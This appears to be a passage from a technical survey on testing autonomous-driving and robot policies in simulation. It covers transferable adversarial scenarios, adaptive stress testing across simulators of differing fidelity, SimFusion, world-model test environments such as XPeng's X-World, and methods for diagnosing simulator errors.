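In *Generating Transferable Adversarial Simulation Scenarios for Self-Driving via Neural Rendering*, Abeysirigoonawardena, Xie and colleagues (2023) tested whether failures found with gradients in a learned visual model of a place also occur in the place itself. They searched for scene changes that made a camera-based driving policy leave its lane, then tried the same changes in CARLA and with a small real car on an indoor track.

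The table shows the car's total deviation from the center of its lane over each run. The scales differ between CARLA and the real track. The last column compares the increase in deviation in the real or CARLA scene with the increase in the learned model.

| Test | Unchanged scene | Changed scene, learned model | Changed scene, CARLA or real car | Increase carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, straight | 1,166 | 2,347 | 1,702 | 45% |
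| CARLA, right turn | 1,315 | 4,105 | 2,101 | 28% |
| CARLA, left turn | 1,448 | 4,125 | 2,240 | 30% |
| Real car, changed camera feed | 48 | 157 | 248 | 183% |
| Real car, changed surroundings | 48 | 157 | 76 | 26% |

The failures carried over to CARLA, but with less than half of the added deviation. On the real track, the effect was strong when the team altered the car's video feed and much weaker when they altered its surroundings. The average increase from altering the surroundings was 28, with a standard deviation of 48, which is weak evidence by itself. However, the car sometimes left the track, which never happened with random changes.

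Gradients helped in this search, because random changes had almost no effect on the real car, with average deviations of 46 and 47. But the study varied only the appearance and placement of objects, so it provides no evidence about failures that depend on tire grip or contact.

### Combining cheap and accurate simulators

Testers can also use a faster, less accurate simulator to guide a search in an accurate one. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer, 2021) does this without simulator gradients. It uses reinforcement learning to train an adversary to cause a crash in the faster simulator, then uses that crash as a starting point in the accurate one.

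The method first starts the adversary near the end of the crash, where it needs only a few steps to cause a failure. Each time the adversary succeeds, the starting point moves earlier, until it can cause a crash from the beginning. The adversary doesn't have to copy the original crash exactly, so it can adapt to differences between the simulators. If the starting point moves back five times in a row without a failure, the method rejects the crash as false. These early attempts are short, so rejecting a false crash takes relatively little computation.

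The team tested a rule-based car approaching a pedestrian at a crosswalk, with four differences between the simulators.

| Simplification in the cheap simulator | Cheap steps | Accurate steps, with the cheap crash | Accurate steps, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer time steps | 25,600 | 19,760 | 44,800 |
| Rounded positions and speeds | 57,200 | 13,320 | 46,800 |
| No filter for noisy measurements | 112,000 | 18,600 | 44,800 |
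| Simplified perception | 100,000 | 6,330 | 135,000 |

The method needed 4.7% to 44.1% as many steps in the high-fidelity simulator as a search without the low-fidelity one. In the first three tests, however, it took more steps in total, so it saves time only if the low-fidelity steps are much faster. Koren and colleagues warn that starting from crashes found in the low-fidelity simulator could make a search miss failures that have no close equivalent there, so they advise against using the results to estimate a failure probability. More recently, *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) applies adaptive stress testing to ship collision avoidance without simulator gradients.

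For each scenario, SimFusion, by Sorokin and colleagues, chooses between a low-compute simulator and a detailed one. It trains a classifier on scenarios run in both simulators to predict whether the outcomes will agree. An evolutionary search then proposes new scenarios. Each runs in the low-compute simulator if the classifier predicts agreement with high confidence, and otherwise in the detailed one. The table shows the average number of failures confirmed in the detailed simulator over six searches. The surrogate-assisted method trains a model to predict each scenario's danger score and skips the simulation when the prediction is clear enough.

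| Task and time limit | Cheap simulator only | Detailed simulator only | Surrogate-assisted | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking, 3 hours | 17 | 76 | 164 | 247 |
| Another car cuts in, 2.5 hours | 0 | 129 | 88 | 177 |
| Lane change in traffic, 6 hours | 6 | 16 | 37 | 44 |

In the emergency-braking task, SimFusion took 62 seconds per confirmed failure, compared with 99 for the surrogate-assisted method, including the time to train each model. For SimFusion, the team spread the one-time training over six searches, so the time per failure would be higher for a single search.

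Searches that used only the simpler simulator found no confirmed failures in the cut-in task, even though each ran about 600 scenarios. Gradient searches that rely on similar simplifications, such as KING with its bicycle model, may have the same problem.

Much of SimFusion's gain appears to have come from mixing the two simulators rather than from the classifier, which Sorokin and colleagues credit for its success. In their control test, SimFusion found only 17% and 22% more failures than a version that chose between the simulators at random. By that measure, random choice accounts for about 70% of the improvement over using the detailed simulator alone.

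The classifier also became less accurate during the emergency-braking search. It had correctly identified 97% of agreements in the original data, but only 72% in a small sample from the search. When the team reran some scenarios that had been safe in the simpler simulator, 20% failed in the detailed one for emergency braking and 16% for the lane change.

Neither method uses gradients, but both could be combined with a gradient search. A differentiable simulator could supply the initial crash for Koren and colleagues' method, or serve as the faster simulator in SimFusion. A fair test would compare confirmed failures per hour with and without gradients, and would include random replays of safe scenarios.

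### Learned world models as test environments

Some developers now test driving policies inside world models, neural networks that generate what the car's cameras would show after each action. XPeng's *X-World 1.6* (2026) generates video for seven cameras, which the policy uses to choose its next action. Engineers can control other vehicles, road markings and traffic lights. They can start the simulation shortly before a recorded failure to check whether a policy fails in the same way, then vary the traffic at the same location.

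XPeng evaluates the generated video in detail, including whether objects keep their appearance and whether the camera views agree. These checks are useful, but a consistent video can still show a car stopping unrealistically fast. XPeng also reports that internal road testers noticed improvements in policies trained with the system, but gives no quantitative road-test results. A safety tester would need to know how often failures in the model recur on the road, and how often runs that are safe in the model are unsafe on the road.

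A world model is a neural network, so gradients can in principle pass through it. But XPeng's published uses, replaying failures and training policies from rewards, don't require the derivative of a crash with respect to the scenario. Computing that derivative would also be slow. Even without a backward pass, the optimized system generates about 1.3 sets of seven images per second on a server with four processors, so 1,000 rollouts of 100 steps would take about 22 hours.

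The learned scenes of Abeysirigoonawardena and colleagues provide the closest evidence that gradients through a learned visual model can find failures that also occur in the real world. Their models were much narrower, since each represented one place and the search didn't change how traffic moved. The longest gradients in the humanoid experiments described earlier were unreliable, which is a reason for caution about learned models of motion.

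Standard accuracy tests may not reveal whether a learned model is good enough. Singh fine-tuned 18 copies of the released robot model, and all of them predicted the robot's motion better than the original did, both one and eight steps ahead, but 13 produced policies that failed. The model's uncertainty estimates ranked predictions correctly by error but were far too small. Only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one predicted standard deviation, compared with 68% for a well-calibrated estimate. Running a policy with known behavior inside each model may be a more useful test, and it ranked the models well in one of Singh's secondary analyses. A tester could do the same with a policy whose real failures are already recorded.

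### Finding which part of the simulator is wrong

*Physical AI* (2026) argues that when a replay's result differs from the simulator's, the tester needs to find out why before changing anything, because different gaps need different remedies. For example, if a benchmark counts a badly placed object as a success, the tester has to correct the definition of success, and a better friction model won't help.

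A differentiable simulator makes it easy to adjust parameters until the simulation matches a recording, but a good match can be misleading. In the two-car example, the real car with the one-second brake delay ends with a gap of 10 − 3d metres. The simulator has no parameter for the delay, but setting brake effectiveness to zero reproduces this gap exactly. The engineer would conclude that the brakes don't work at all, when they only respond late.

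Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael's method can detect when no single parameter explains a simulator's error. It starts with equations that should always hold in a correct simulator, such as a fixed distance between two joints or the conservation of energy. The first stage checks each equation against simulated motion to find which one fails. The second stage works out what equation the faulty simulator follows instead, then looks for a single parameter change that would explain it, such as a mass of 1.3 instead of 1.0.

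The method was tested on 15 faults inserted into simulations of a two-link pendulum and a robot arm. With noise-free data, the first stage found the right equation for all 15. The second stage named the correct parameter for all seven faults caused by a single wrong parameter. It also correctly reported that no parameter explained seven other faults, such as a missing term in the equations of motion. Simpler statistical tests could also detect faults, and one located 14 of the 15 when given the same equation errors, so most of the benefit came from knowing which equations to check.

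The time step can limit this method as well. At the pendulum's default step of 0.2 seconds, the simulation itself gained or lost so much energy that the first stage couldn't locate even a 30% error in a mass or length. At 0.05 seconds, the first stage located errors of 0.1%.

With a small amount of measurement noise, the second stage identified only two of the seven wrong parameters. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael therefore recommend this stage for comparing simulators, not for analyzing recordings from real hardware. It also doesn't yet cover walking robots with many contacts. If a hardware test contradicts the simulator, testing components separately may be more informative. For example, an engineer who switches off the policy and commands the real car to brake would see the one-second delay directly.
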